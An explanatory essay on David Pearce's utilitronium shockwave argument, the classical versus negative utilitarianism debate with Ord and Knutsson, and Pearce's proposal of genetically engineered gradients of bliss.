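# David Pearce on the Utilitronium Shockwave and Gradients of Bliss

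## What is a utilitronium shockwave, and why might classical utilitarianism require one?

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that biotechnology can and should abolish suffering. He studied philosophy at Brasenose College, Oxford, and set out his programme for all creatures able to feel in his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). In 1998 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, which promotes the use of technology to extend human capacities. These details come from his biography on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, meaning he thinks morality is about preventing and ending suffering, not adding pleasure.

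Pearce derives the utilitronium shockwave from classical utilitarianism, a theory he does not hold. It says that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. On this view, enough pleasure can make up for any amount of pain, and the obligation to create more pleasure never ends. Pearce uses Henry Sidgwick's term "hedonic zero" for the neutral point between unpleasant and pleasant experience. Once nobody falls below hedonic zero, a negative utilitarian, who aims only to minimize suffering, has nothing left to do, but a classical utilitarian must still create all the pleasure possible above it. Pearce asks what would happen if someone with very advanced technology took that task literally.

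### The words and where they came from

Utilitronium is matter and energy arranged to produce the most utility possible. The word is modeled on "computronium", an older term for matter arranged to compute as much as possible. A utilitronium shockwave is the spread of this material outward at close to the speed of light, converting all matter it reaches.

It is uncertain who coined "utilitronium". A user named PeerInfinity created an entry for it on 7 June 2010 in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In the first version, which was little more than a placeholder, PeerInfinity wrote that commenters on the forum had already mentioned the concept (LessWrong, 2010), so the idea is older than the entry, and the word may be too. That version also linked to a page on the "utilitronium shockwave", so that phrase was in use by then.

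PeerInfinity soon added a guess that the classical utilitarian's version would be computronium simulating minds that feel as much pleasure as a mind can. PeerInfinity had cut the guess by 9 June, and in July another user, Vladimir Nesov, rewrote the entry. The current text, Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium*, defines the material as "relatively homogeneous matter optimized for maximum utility", whose composition depends on whose utility is at stake, so utilitronium for a machine with paperclips as its only goal is paperclips.

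"Hedonium" is a narrower term with a clearer history, meaning matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, the word first appeared in Carl Shulman's blog essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which also introduced "dolorium" for matter optimised for pain. Bostrom then used "hedonium" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A LessWrong entry gives "orgasmium" as a synonym and describes a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in constant supreme bliss.

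Some writers use "utilitronium" as a synonym for "hedonium", while others use it for whatever a given theory counts as the ultimate good, which for a preference utilitarian would be satisfied preferences. Pearce uses it for matter optimised for bliss.

### From the greatest total to the shockwave

The argument appears in Pearce's *Social Media*, a collection of his Facebook postings from 2012 and 2013, and in Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), an essay for a volume on the idea that machine intelligence will overtake our own. He never numbers the premises, but they come to something like this:

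1. Only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, whoever feels them and wherever.
2. The right act is the one that leads to the greatest total of pleasure minus pain.
3. Some arrangement of matter and energy yields more pleasure than living minds do with the same resources.
4. Pleasure in the far future counts as much as pleasure now.
5. So anyone with the technology ought to convert all the matter within reach into the best such arrangement.

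Pearce imagines spreading utilitronium with von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that land, build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. The probes would cross our galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the supercluster that contains it. The accelerating expansion of the universe seems to put galaxies beyond that out of reach, though he adds that cosmology is still changing and the limit might move. Because more galaxies move out of reach over time, a later launch would reach fewer of them.

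Classical utilitarianism makes no exception for matter that is already part of a person. A human body produces modest, intermittent pleasure, and if its material could produce far more in another form, the theory favours that form. Pearce therefore writes that the best outcome by this standard "entails the extinction of intelligent life". He is more guarded about whether classical utilitarians are obliged to bring it about. He writes that the classical utilitarian "seems" committed to doing so, and in one posting he acknowledges counterarguments but is not sure that they work.

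According to Pearce, utilitarians overlooked for two centuries that their theory might require a utilitronium shockwave because it began as an ethic for legislators, who can change taxes, prisons and schools but have to take the human nervous system as given. The implication became clear only when people began to think about technologies that could redesign the nervous system or do without it.

The empirical part of the argument depends mainly on the claim that something could produce pleasure better than living minds do, which Pearce supports with an evolutionary argument. He thinks genes could have encoded lifelong bliss as easily as the moods we have, but natural selection worked against it because discontent, jealousy, anxiety and constant striving helped our ancestors leave offspring. Human brains also contain feedback mechanisms that return mood towards its usual level after good fortune,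 and the "hedonic hotspots" that generate intense pleasure in mammals, in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, measure only about a cubic centimetre each. If this is right, living creatures are nowhere near the maximum possible pleasure, since nothing ever selected for it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) reach a similar conclusion by a different route in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They argue that biological minds are a small part of the space of possible minds, and that engineered ones could turn out to be "utility monsters", Robert Nozick's name for beings that get far more welfare from resources than we do.

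This makes the claim plausible but doesn't show what to build. Pearce concedes that neuroscientists do not know the molecular signature of pure bliss, even in the hotspots. There is also disagreement about the raw material. PeerInfinity's early guess was simulated minds on a computer, and Shulman's essay likewise starts from very efficient computers that emulate nervous systems. Pearce thinks that digital computers are "zombies", with no experience at all. If he is right, a classical utilitarian who launched that version of the shockwave would destroy everything of value and create no pleasure.

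The conclusion depends on the premise about time. To discount is to give a benefit less weight the later it comes. People have ordinary reasons to do so, such as the chance that the future won't turn out as planned, but Pearce sets that kind of uncertainty aside. He holds that a classical utilitarian can't discount a benefit merely because it comes later. Without a discount, a benefit counts in full whenever it arrives. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit *t* years away has its value divided by 1.01^*t*, so one that arrives in 1,000 years counts for about 1/21,000 of what it would count for today.

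Over cosmic distances, even a tiny discount rate is decisive. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe launched now would need at least 2.5 million years to create any pleasure there. Over that time, a discount rate of 0.001 per cent a year would shrink the value of a benefit by a factor of about 72 billion. Andromeda's roughly one trillion stars would together count for as much as some fourteen stars converted today. A planner using that rate would have little reason to expand beyond its own neighbourhood.

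Pearce argues that if classical utilitarians do not discount future happiness, they would be obliged to work towards a shockwave even if it were centuries or millennia away, and "should presumably be devoting most time and resources" to it. A zero discount rate is not enough to establish this, because someone living a thousand years before the first launch would also need some way to make it more likely, larger or earlier. Pearce himself thinks that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians should work for varied and intelligent happiness instead.

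Pearce distinguishes the shockwave from wireheading by its effect on others. Wireheading is the direct stimulation of one's own reward system, so that pleasure no longer depends on achieving anything. A wirehead has no wish to turn other people into wireheads, just as a heroin addict has no drive to addict the world, and creatures who retire into private bliss tend to leave no descendants. A shockwave would be the deliberate project of an advanced civilisation that could still plan. It would endanger others because the agent would be trying to maximise total bliss, no matter whose it is, and no amount would be enough.

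### Does the most pleasure mean uniform matter?

Most people are repelled by the idea of a universe full of identical matter, but it follows from a few assumptions. Suppose that a cubic metre of matter can take many forms and that one of them yields the most pleasure. If pleasures add up, and what happens in one cubic metre doesn't affect the next, the best universe repeats that form everywhere, because any other form would yield less pleasure.

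The argument fails if the value of each cubic metre depends on what the others contain. It does if friendship, discovery or variety matters in itself, so according to Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium*, no homogeneous material is best for complex values. Classical utilitarians cannot make this objection, because they value variety only for the pleasure it brings. But even for them, the value of a cubic metre may depend on the others, because the parts of a mind depend on one another and a single mind may be much larger than a cubic metre.

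In his postings, Pearce questions the common assumption that utilitronium would be homogeneous, writing that "This remains to be shown." He argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that if we think it worse to torture one vast sentient being than to inflict a trillion separate pinpricks, then by the same reasoning a few "Jupiter minds", each the size of a planet and capable of sublime experience, might be preferable to the largest possible number of specks of "micro-bliss". He does not settle how to weigh quantity against intensity, and concludes that even on classical utilitarian assumptions the best arrangement of matter is "very much an open question".

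A small difference in how pleasure scales with a mind's size could determine whether matter should go into one large mind or many small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind of size *m* yields *m*^1.1 units of pleasure. One mind of size 1,000 then yields about 1,995 units, while a thousand minds of size 1 yield 1,000, so the matter should go into the large mind. If the exponent is 0.9 instead, the large mind yields only about 501 units, half as much as the small ones. The gap grows with scale. Jupiter has around 10^27 times the mass of a human brain, and at that ratio an exponent of 1.1 means one planetary mind yields about 500 times as much pleasure as the same mass in brain-sized minds. With an exponent of 0.9, it yields about a five-hundredth as much. Nobody knows what the exponent is, or whether a single exponent would hold over such a range.

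Either way, a classical utilitarian would find the best design and copy it, so some repetition would remain, but the result need not be bland. A universe of Jupiter minds would repeat at the scale of planets, yet each mind could be as intricate inside as anything alive today, provided that the intricacy adds to the pleasure.

It is unclear, though, whether the Jupiter minds are supposed to produce more pleasure or a better kind that deserves extra weight. Under strict classical utilitarianism, only the amount matters. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) argues in a critique of Shulman's essay that material optimised from a hedonistic utilitarian standpoint would maximise the sum of pleasure, not its intensity, and would consist of mild pleasures if many of them gave a larger sum than a few extreme ones. He leaves open whether it is better to stack units of pleasure on top of one another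 or to lay them side by side. The intuition about torture and pinpricks is therefore weaker support than it looks. It may reflect a sense that intense experience contains more units than we would naively assign to it, which a classical utilitarian can accept, or a belief that no number of pinpricks adds up to torture, which would mean giving up on the simple total.

Duration raises a similar difficulty. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as unresolved whether the length of a pleasure or pain should be measured in clock time or by how long it seems to the subject. The answer could matter more than size to a designer of utilitronium. If subjective time is what counts, and a faster mind experiences more of it, the ideal material runs as fast as physics permits, and a year of it could contain many subjective years of bliss.

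The economist Philip Trammell adds a consideration about cost. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, starts from self-copying robots that turn planets into hedonium, and supposes that the cost of an experience is convex: each further step in pleasantness costs more than the step before. The robots would then not maximise total welfare by perfecting each planet. They would do better to produce a mix of mediocre experiences and put the savings into expansion. (The name presumably plays on "muzak and potatoes", Derek Parfit's phrase for a life barely worth living.)

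Suppose an experience of intensity *x* takes 4 units of energy to set up and another *x*² to run, and 100 units are available. At intensity 10, each experience takes 104 units, which is more than the whole supply. At intensity 4, each takes 20, so there can be five, for a total intensity of 20. At intensity 2, each takes 8, which allows 12.5 on average, for a total of 25. At intensity 1, each takes 5, for a total of 20. The best level is 2, far below what the technology can do.

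Trammell's conclusion has a limit of its own. Over a finite time, the returns to spreading through space diminish, and it is generally better to raise the quality of what one already holds. In the example, suppose that there are only five places to put an experience. Five at intensity 2 give a total of 10 and leave 60 units of energy unspent, while five at intensity 4 use the whole budget and give 20. Pearce's cosmic horizon is a similar constraint. If the expansion of the universe caps the number of reachable galaxies, a patient civilisation will eventually run out of new places before it runs out of energy, and the classical utilitarian will go back to making each place more intense. The mediocre universe therefore looks more like an early phase, while the civilisation is still spreading, than a final state. How far the intensity would then climb depends on how much energy each increase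 requires, which nobody has measured.

### Does pleasure cost as much energy as pain?

Shulman's 2012 essay compares how much pleasure and how much pain a given amount of energy could produce. He defines H as the units of pleasure per joule from the most efficient possible hedonium, and D as the units of pain per joule from the most efficient possible dolorium. By default, he expects H to equal D, on grounds of symmetry.

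Human experience seems to suggest otherwise, since the worst agonies strike many people as stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman's evolutionary explanation is that a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single act of sex increases it, so selection may have made the pain of injury more intense than the pleasure of orgasm. That asymmetry would come from how evolution shaped our nervous systems, and engineers designing new ones would not have to reproduce it.

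The ratio of D to H matters to the argument for a shockwave mainly because a launch could go wrong. If the probes were certain to work, any amount of pleasure would be better than inert rock. Suppose that a launch has probability *p* of filling the reachable universe with hedonium and probability *q*, through error or malice, of filling it with dolorium. Its expected value is proportional to *p*H − *q*D, which is positive only if *p*/*q* is greater than D/H. If D equals H, as Shulman's symmetry implies, success only has to be more likely than disaster. If the same resources could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, success would have to be more than ten times as likely as disaster.

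In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding objects that Shulman assumes the symmetry without justifying it. Vinding also finds it plausible that no experience is better than a wholly undisturbed state of mind, a view with roots in Epicurus, who held that the absence of pain was the limit of pleasure. If that is correct, H would be zero, hedonium could not exist, and sending probes to a lifeless star would achieve nothing of value. Most people who have been very happy will find this hard to believe, but Vinding can cite the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of unusually intense bliss and still denies that pleasure exists as a positive.

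Knutsson's complaint is more basic. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and invents the "fearon" and the "pridon" as their units. The question has no answer until somebody explains what one fearon is, and he thinks talk of pleasure and pain per joule has the same problem. One proposal in the literature uses the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice as the unit. That may work for a person in a laboratory comparing moderate pleasures. It is much less clear what the unit would mean for hardware built to produce as many such differences as possible, which might seem to us to score extremely high without feeling especially good.

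Pearce's argument has this problem too. Converting matter into whatever yields the most pleasure makes sense only if the totals for different designs can be compared, even for designs as unlike as a Jupiter mind and a cloud of micro-bliss. Classical utilitarians can reply that rough comparisons are often possible, and that a lifetime of joy plainly contains more pleasure than a lifetime of boredom. That reply supports the judgement that some possible minds would be much happier than ours, but it does not identify a single best material, and without one the probes would have nothing definite to build.

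## Which is the greater threat to life, classical or negative utilitarianism?

Philosophers usually accuse negative utilitarianism, rather than classical utilitarianism, of implying that the world should be destroyed. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) that anyone who followed the theory through "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)", because this would cause far less suffering than everyday life does. R. N. Smart had made the same argument in 1958, in the paper that gave the theory its name. Most people want humanity to continue because they see something good in it, but a negative utilitarian who gives happiness no weight cannot offer that reason. Ord adds that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported the theory. Knutsson complained in 2016 that Ord's essay makes strong claims without citing the publications that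 challenge them.

In a reply to Ord that opens *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, Pearce argues that classical utilitarianism is the greater threat to life. He says that a negative utilitarian's duties end when suffering does, so a negative utilitarian can leave a happy civilisation alone, while a classical utilitarian has to replace it with utilitronium. Pearce suggests that people who study existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of intelligent life, have their long-term assessment "back-to-front".

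Ord and Pearce could both be right, because Ord's charge is about the present world, which is full of suffering, while Pearce's reply is about a future one where suffering has ended and the probes are ready to launch.

Pearce concedes a good deal about the present. BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, an essay he signed in 2005, accepts that if someone could destroy the world painlessly, logic would compel a negative utilitarian to agree to it. His defence is that nobody could, because even contemplating the project would cause distress. This is weak as it stands, because a theory that minimises suffering has to compare the plan's distress with the vastly greater suffering it would prevent. His practical reasons are better. Hardly anyone will ever accept the plan, so promoting it upsets people for nothing. He adds in his postings that wild animals would go on suffering without us, and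 that only humans or their successors could end that suffering.

### The genie's offer

Ord also calls the stricter versions of negative utilitarianism "devastatingly callous". He imagines a utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes. Absolute negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, gives nobody a reason to prevent this. In a second case, someone there smells a rose and pricks a thumb on its thorn, and the pleasure outweighs the pain. But under lexical negative utilitarianism no happiness can outweigh any suffering, so it would be right to reduce the whole utopia to muzak and potatoes if that prevented the prick.

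Pearce replies that callousness means indifference to someone's suffering, and that failing to make happy people happier is not callous. He then offers a case of his own. A genie will give him bliss that grows super-exponentially, at the price of agony for Ord that grows exponentially. To put invented numbers on it, let the bliss in year *n* be 2^(*n*²) units and the agony 2^*n*:

| Year | Bliss | Agony | Net total | Net total if agony counts tenfold |
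|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −18 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 | −24 |
| 3 | 512 | 8 | 504 | 432 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 65,520 | 65,376 |

A classical utilitarian accepts, and the case for accepting gets stronger as the agony gets worse. By year ten the victim's agony has reached 1,024 units, and the net total for that year is about 10^30. A negative utilitarian refuses because they consider only the agony.

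Giving extra weight to suffering only delays the point at which the bargain becomes worth accepting, because bliss that grows this fast eventually outweighs agony multiplied by any fixed number. If agony counts tenfold, the first two years are losses, but the third more than makes up for them. Pearce suspects that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would have to accept too. Someone could still refuse if their theory counted additional bliss for less and less. If bliss counted only by its logarithm to base 2, it would be worth 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in the first five years, against agony of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and agony would outweigh bliss every year from the fifth on.

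The example is persuasive partly because one person suffers for another's pleasure. A milder trade-off seems more acceptable when the same person has both the suffering and the pleasure. People go to the gym, or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, because they expect the enjoyment to be worth the discomfort. Ord imagines that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. Absolute and lexical negative utilitarianism both forbid this, even though everyone would be better off in their own judgment. The genie example is therefore a good argument against unlimited trade-offs between people, but a much weaker one for ignoring happiness. It also has little bearing on survival, since both people in it stay alive.

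### Would a negative utilitarian leave the world alone?

Pearce's own statements are some of the best evidence against his comparison. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview marking thirty years since his manifesto, he affirms that non-existence would have been better than "suffering-filled Darwinian life" and calls reality fundamentally evil. He doesn't propose to act on this, because "the world has no OFF switch". The nearest candidate is a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached, and he dismisses engineering one as science fiction. This is an objection to the means, so if somebody found the switch, his theory would favour pressing it, unless keeping the world going would prevent more suffering elsewhere. In *David Pearce on Longtermism*, he calls the same event a "nirvana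 shockwave" and thinks some Buddhist-leaning negative utilitarians could regard it as sound long-term planning.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce warns that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity. He thinks compassionate negative utilitarians with skills in bioweapons, nanorobotics or artificial intelligence "may quite conceivably take direct action". In 2005, he had been confident that neither bioterrorism nor nuclear war would kill everyone.

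For the near future, then, Ord seems to be right that negative utilitarianism is the greater threat. Releasing a lethal pathogen wouldn't require the self-copying spacecraft or the science of pure bliss that a utilitronium shockwave would, and a negative utilitarian already has a motive to do it. Pearce wants to remove that motive. He argues that uncontrollable suffering leads to nihilism, so if gene editing made everyone constitutionally happy, hardly anyone would want to end the world. This would give classical utilitarians who worry about extinction their own reason to abolish suffering. But the motive may not disappear soon, since Pearce told Joy he fears that suffering will continue for at least several centuries.

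Suppose the programme succeeds and nobody suffers any more. A negative utilitarian could still have a reason to end the happy world, because suffering might return. If a relapse has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would cause a billion units of suffering, the expected suffering is 1,000 units, and painlessly ending the world would reduce that to zero. The civilisation's happiness, however great, isn't counted in this calculation.

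Pearce's answer is "multiple genetic safeguards" that would make unpleasant states physiologically impossible and eventually inconceivable. Safeguards can make the probability of suffering very small, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that it was zero, and for an absolute negative utilitarian any remaining risk counts in favour of ending the world. Genetic safeguards also protect only creatures with genomes. Pearce is convinced that digital computers cannot suffer, but he grants that if they can support minds, his project "would be transformed".

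Pearce's postings suggest a better defence. He thinks our superintelligent descendants may turn out to be responsible for the whole Hubble volume, roughly the part of the universe we can observe. If they could expect to prevent more than 1,000 units of suffering there, a negative utilitarian should want them to survive. A negative utilitarian should also want this if trying to end the world painlessly would risk more suffering than the relapse. But both arguments value the happy civilisation only as a way of preventing suffering, and its safety would depend on estimates nobody can yet make.

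### When happiness breaks ties

In the 2025 interview, Pearce accepts the label "lexical negative utilitarian", which he says he learned from Wikipedia. By the definition he gives there, happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. This seems to undo his reply to Ord, because a lexical negative utilitarian ranks outcomes without suffering by their total happiness, exactly as a classical utilitarian does. If a happy civilisation contains no suffering and could be converted into utilitronium without hurting anybody, the two outcomes tie on suffering, and a lexical negative utilitarian must prefer utilitronium because it contains far more happiness.

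This is an inference from the definition, and Pearce does not appear to have answered it. Shortly after accepting the lexical label, he repeats that negative utilitarianism does not oblige a superintelligence to obliterate a blissful civilisation. That is true of the absolute version, and he also takes the absolute view when he tells Joy that ending experience below hedonic zero "is all that ethically matters". He comes closest to a reply when he argues that negative utilitarians have reason to build a paradise because they want to remove even the faintest regret that life isn't better. That reason lapses once nobody feels any regret, so it stops short of requiring utilitronium. The argument needs no tiebreaker, so Pearce could drop the lexical label and keep most of what he wants.

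Without the tiebreaker, a negative utilitarian is permitted either to leave a happy world alone or to end it painlessly, because neither outcome contains any suffering. Ord makes a similar objection, that under a theory with no obligation to increase happiness, destroying happiness cannot be wrong either. The tiebreaker rules out the empty world because it contains less happiness, but the same reasoning calls for a utilitronium shockwave. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* describes a "Buddhist" alternative that values intense pleasure and meditative tranquillity equally. This removes any duty to launch a shockwave, but also any reason to prefer Ord's utopia to an equally untroubled life of quiet contentment.

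Exact ties may be rare in practice. Any launch would change the odds of suffering somewhere, and for a lexical negative utilitarian the smallest change in those odds matters more than any amount of bliss. If the probes might malfunction and create pain, that would count against launching, but it would count in favour if uniform bliss were less likely to relapse into suffering than minds whose moods still vary.

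Ord takes Pearce to hold a third view, that happiness can make up for minor suffering but not for suffering beyond some threshold. On this view the shockwave could come sooner, since the duty to add happiness might take priority while small pains remained. Ord objects that a long series of barely detectable steps in intensity connects agony to a pinprick, so a threshold would mean that one of those steps makes suffering infinitely worse. Pearce himself wrote in 2005 that separating real suffering from trivial pain "seems ad hoc" and asked who would decide where the line falls.

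### Killing everyone and replacing them

The objection that negative utilitarianism would justify destroying the world favors classical utilitarianism only if the classical theory avoids a similar objection. Knutsson (2019) argues in *The world destruction argument* that it does not. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone and replace them with genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines, which increases total well-being, perhaps only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, which he credits to Pearce, the victims already live without any suffering. Classical utilitarianism, which Knutsson calls traditional utilitarianism, justifies the killing in both cases. Negative utilitarianism faces a similar problem in another paradise case, also drawn from Pearce, where a little mild suffering remains and the theory justifies killing everyone to prevent it.

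Knutsson finds the implications of classical utilitarianism harder to accept than those of negative utilitarianism. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder. Creating happier beings does not seem to him a good enough reason to kill. He also doubts that negative utilitarians are more likely than classical utilitarians to face a situation where killing everyone would be right. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a pathogen that killed everyone would be extremely difficult to make. Artificial general intelligence could cause extinction, but it might then fill space with new sentient beings, some of whom would suffer, which gives a negative utilitarian a strong reason not to release it.

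He concludes that arguments of this kind are no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. This only compares the two theories, so one could accept it and still reject both. His judgement also rests partly on a belief that few people share, that no experience is ever better than neutral. Anyone who thinks happiness is a positive good will see more to lose in an empty world than he does.

In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, the forum user richard_ngo (2019) asked utilitarians whether they accept the conclusion. Carl Shulman, who does not call himself a utilitarian, answered that replacement would be self-defeating. He argued that utilitarians gain more by trading with people who hold other values than by fighting them, so they should commit in advance against replacement. He agreed with Bostrom that refusing to leave existing people even one galaxy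 out of billions would be absurdly overconfident. Pearce has proposed something similar, a reserve for living minds.

Knutsson responded with a hypothetical totalitarian ruler so powerful that nobody else's wishes matter. Shulman suggested that even this ruler might hold back from atrocities, because the ruler could be living in a simulation built to see how such people behave, or because the choice could be evidence of what rulers with other ideologies will do on other planets. Knutsson thought these considerations too speculative to rely on, since a new scientific discovery might overturn them. Shulman granted that a thought experiment could exclude them, and that the ruler would then commit atrocities. He took this as a reason for everyone else to keep such people from power. He thought the reason applied even more strongly to negative utilitarians, because their theory treats no part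 of any life as good in itself, even the parts that the person living it values.

Another user, Wei Dai, proposed a case without conflict, in which almost all humans have become utilitarians and settled the universe when someone invents a way to replace them with happier beings. Wei Dai eventually wrote that utilitarianism endorses their voluntary replacement. Michael St. Jules found this much less repugnant, because the people are acting on their own beliefs and need not harm anyone else. If that reaction is right, a utilitronium shockwave seems monstrous largely because it would also convert those who refuse.

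## Why does Pearce prefer gradients of bliss to uniform bliss?

Pearce proposes to use genetic engineering to raise everyone's hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. Even the worst moods would then lie above hedonic zero, but the differences between moods would remain. He calls the result "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". Every mood would be pleasant, and a mind could still tell from the rises and dips what is going well or badly.

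Suppose moods range from −10 to +10 on an invented scale, and engineers raise them all by 80, to between +70 and +90. A mistake that used to feel like −5 now feels like +75, and a success that used to feel like +5 feels like +85. The gap is still 10 units, so a person has as much reason to avoid the mistake as before. If the 21 whole-number levels are equally likely, each mood carries about 4.4 bits of information both before and after the change, whereas a mood fixed at +90 carries none.

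Pearce argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that intelligence depends on this sensitivity and not on where the range lies. Uniform despair would disable a mind as surely as uniform bliss, but someone whose moods ran from −90 to −70 could think well while always being miserable. HedWeb, Pearce's website, compares mood to a compass. In "hyperthymic" people, whose set-point is unusually high, the needle seems stuck on north, but it still moves. Some of their days are better than others, and their favourite activities make them happier still.

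The shift would still alter some preferences, even if the engineers changed nothing except set-points. It preserves comparisons between moods but changes comparisons between a mood and being dead, which stays at zero. Suppose a climber chooses by expected mood and counts only the day itself. An ordinary day is worth +5, and a climb is worth +10 but carries a 10% chance of death. The climb has an expected value of 9, so the climber goes. After the shift, the ordinary day is worth 85 and the climb 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the climber stays at home. Pearce would probably welcome the extra caution, since he hopes that happy people will not want to end the world.

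### A living example

In Pearce and Joy, Pearce gives Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, as an example of someone with an extremely high set-point. According to Smithsonian Magazine, she is the unnamed patient in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019). At 66 she had a bone removed from the base of her thumb, which is normally very painful afterwards. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and took nothing stronger than paracetamol for pain during her recovery. She also reported many painless cuts and burns, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning.

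Habib and colleagues traced this to two genetic changes. One is a common variant of the gene *FAAH* that makes the enzyme it codes for less active. This enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood anandamide level was 70% higher than the comparison group's. Her son, who has the deletion but not the variant, is only partly insensitive to pain. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues later deleted the same stretch from one chromosome copy in human cells, which cut the amount of RNA coding for the enzyme by about half (*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, 2023).

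She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and reported never panicking, even in a recent road accident. Habib and colleagues describe her as happy, talkative and optimistic. These results fit a high set-point, but the questionnaires count symptoms, so a merely contented person could also score zero. Neither paper includes a measure of how much her mood varies, so we can't tell whether she is an example of gradients or just of cheerfulness.

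Her case also shows what could go wrong. A gradient of bliss is meant to remove the unpleasantness of pain but keep the warning, which Cameron has largely lost. Her hip joint degenerated severely without hurting, and surgeons replaced it when she was 65. She has also long had memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence. Pearce wants researchers to study people like her for "non-obvious pitfalls".

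He described a related problem in 2012. Joe Tsien's team gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning, and the mice became cleverer but also more sensitive to pain. Blocking the receptor reduces both pain and learning. If pain and learning share that much biology, adding 80 to every mood will be harder than it looks on the invented scale. Cameron's case shows that someone can live an active life into old age with very little pain or anxiety, but not that a whole range of moods can move upwards intact.

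### Could machines look after the bliss?

Pearce has wireheading in mind when he says that uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence. Wireheading is very tempting. He notes that starving rats that refuse to cross an electrified grid for food will cross it to stimulate their own reward system.

But the argument from intelligence shows only that blissful matter could not look after itself, and something else could look after it. Pearce believes that digital computers feel nothing, but he wrote in 2012 that an insentient machine might be programmed to turn the world into utilitronium without any insight into what it was doing, and he told Joy much the same in 2025. A machine that can build hedonium can presumably also power and repair it. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, describes an AI with hedonism as its final goal that would create euphoric digital minds without any mental faculty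 that pleasure does not require. The AI would do the planning for these minds.

Pearce could reply that uniform bliss would need conscious inspectors. On his view, a machine that feels nothing cannot tell what anything else feels, so if a fault ended the bliss, the machine might go on maintaining the matter for a billion years. By his own argument, inspectors need moods that vary. This would justify keeping some minds with gradients of bliss, but not a universe of them, since a few inspectors could sample a great deal of matter.

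### Selection and the wirehead

Pearce says orgasmic bliss has no "intentional object", the philosopher's term for what a mental state is about. A father's joy at his daughter's recovery is about her, and it motivates him to keep looking after her. Bliss that isn't about anything doesn't motivate action, so Pearce expects selection to work against minds disposed to feel it constantly. Just as human wireheads would leave few descendants, superintelligences that turn inward will lose ground to those that seek out unoccupied niches, so wireheads will not settle the galaxy. On HedWeb, he tentatively predicts that superintelligent posthumans will live by gradients of bliss.

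This is a good argument against wireheading as the destiny of intelligent life, but it doesn't apply to the shockwave, which Pearce himself distinguishes from wireheading. Utilitronium doesn't have to reproduce, because the probes do that, and selection would act on the probes. A probe that converted every possible competitor into utilitronium would be an evolutionary success, even if the utilitronium was inert.

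Natural selection has not favoured gradients of bliss either. Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) notes that a genetic disposition to hyperthymia is rarer than one to low mood, and points to rank theory, according to which low mood helped our ancestors back down from fights they would have lost. Pearce answers that parents will soon choose their children's genes and will choose happier ones. He may be right, but once deliberate choice replaces blind selection, a civilisation could also choose to protect uniform bliss.

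### Appeal, values and the self

Pearce observes that the prospect of utilitronium appeals to almost no one, apart from a rare "hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity. This is a sensible reason to campaign for gradients instead, and he finds it more fruitful to argue for them in public. He also worries that people will confuse the practical case for ending suffering with wild cosmology. But utilitronium's lack of appeal is little evidence about which outcome is better. Few people are moved by negative utilitarianism either, and Pearce does not count that against it.

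Pearce also gives a reason to distrust the reaction, which is that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of self during it. He asks whether anyone would want a far more intense ecstasy to stop if it were available indefinitely, and whether they should.

Gradients of bliss would disturb people's existing values much less than uniform bliss would. Someone with a higher hedonic set-point could still prefer Shakespeare to Mills & Boon romances and Mozart to Morrissey. Pearce therefore thinks gradients can attract a wider coalition than utilitronium ever could, including utilitarians of every kind, Aristotelians, Buddhists, people who believe in strict moral duties, and anyone else whose ethics does not require involuntary suffering to continue.

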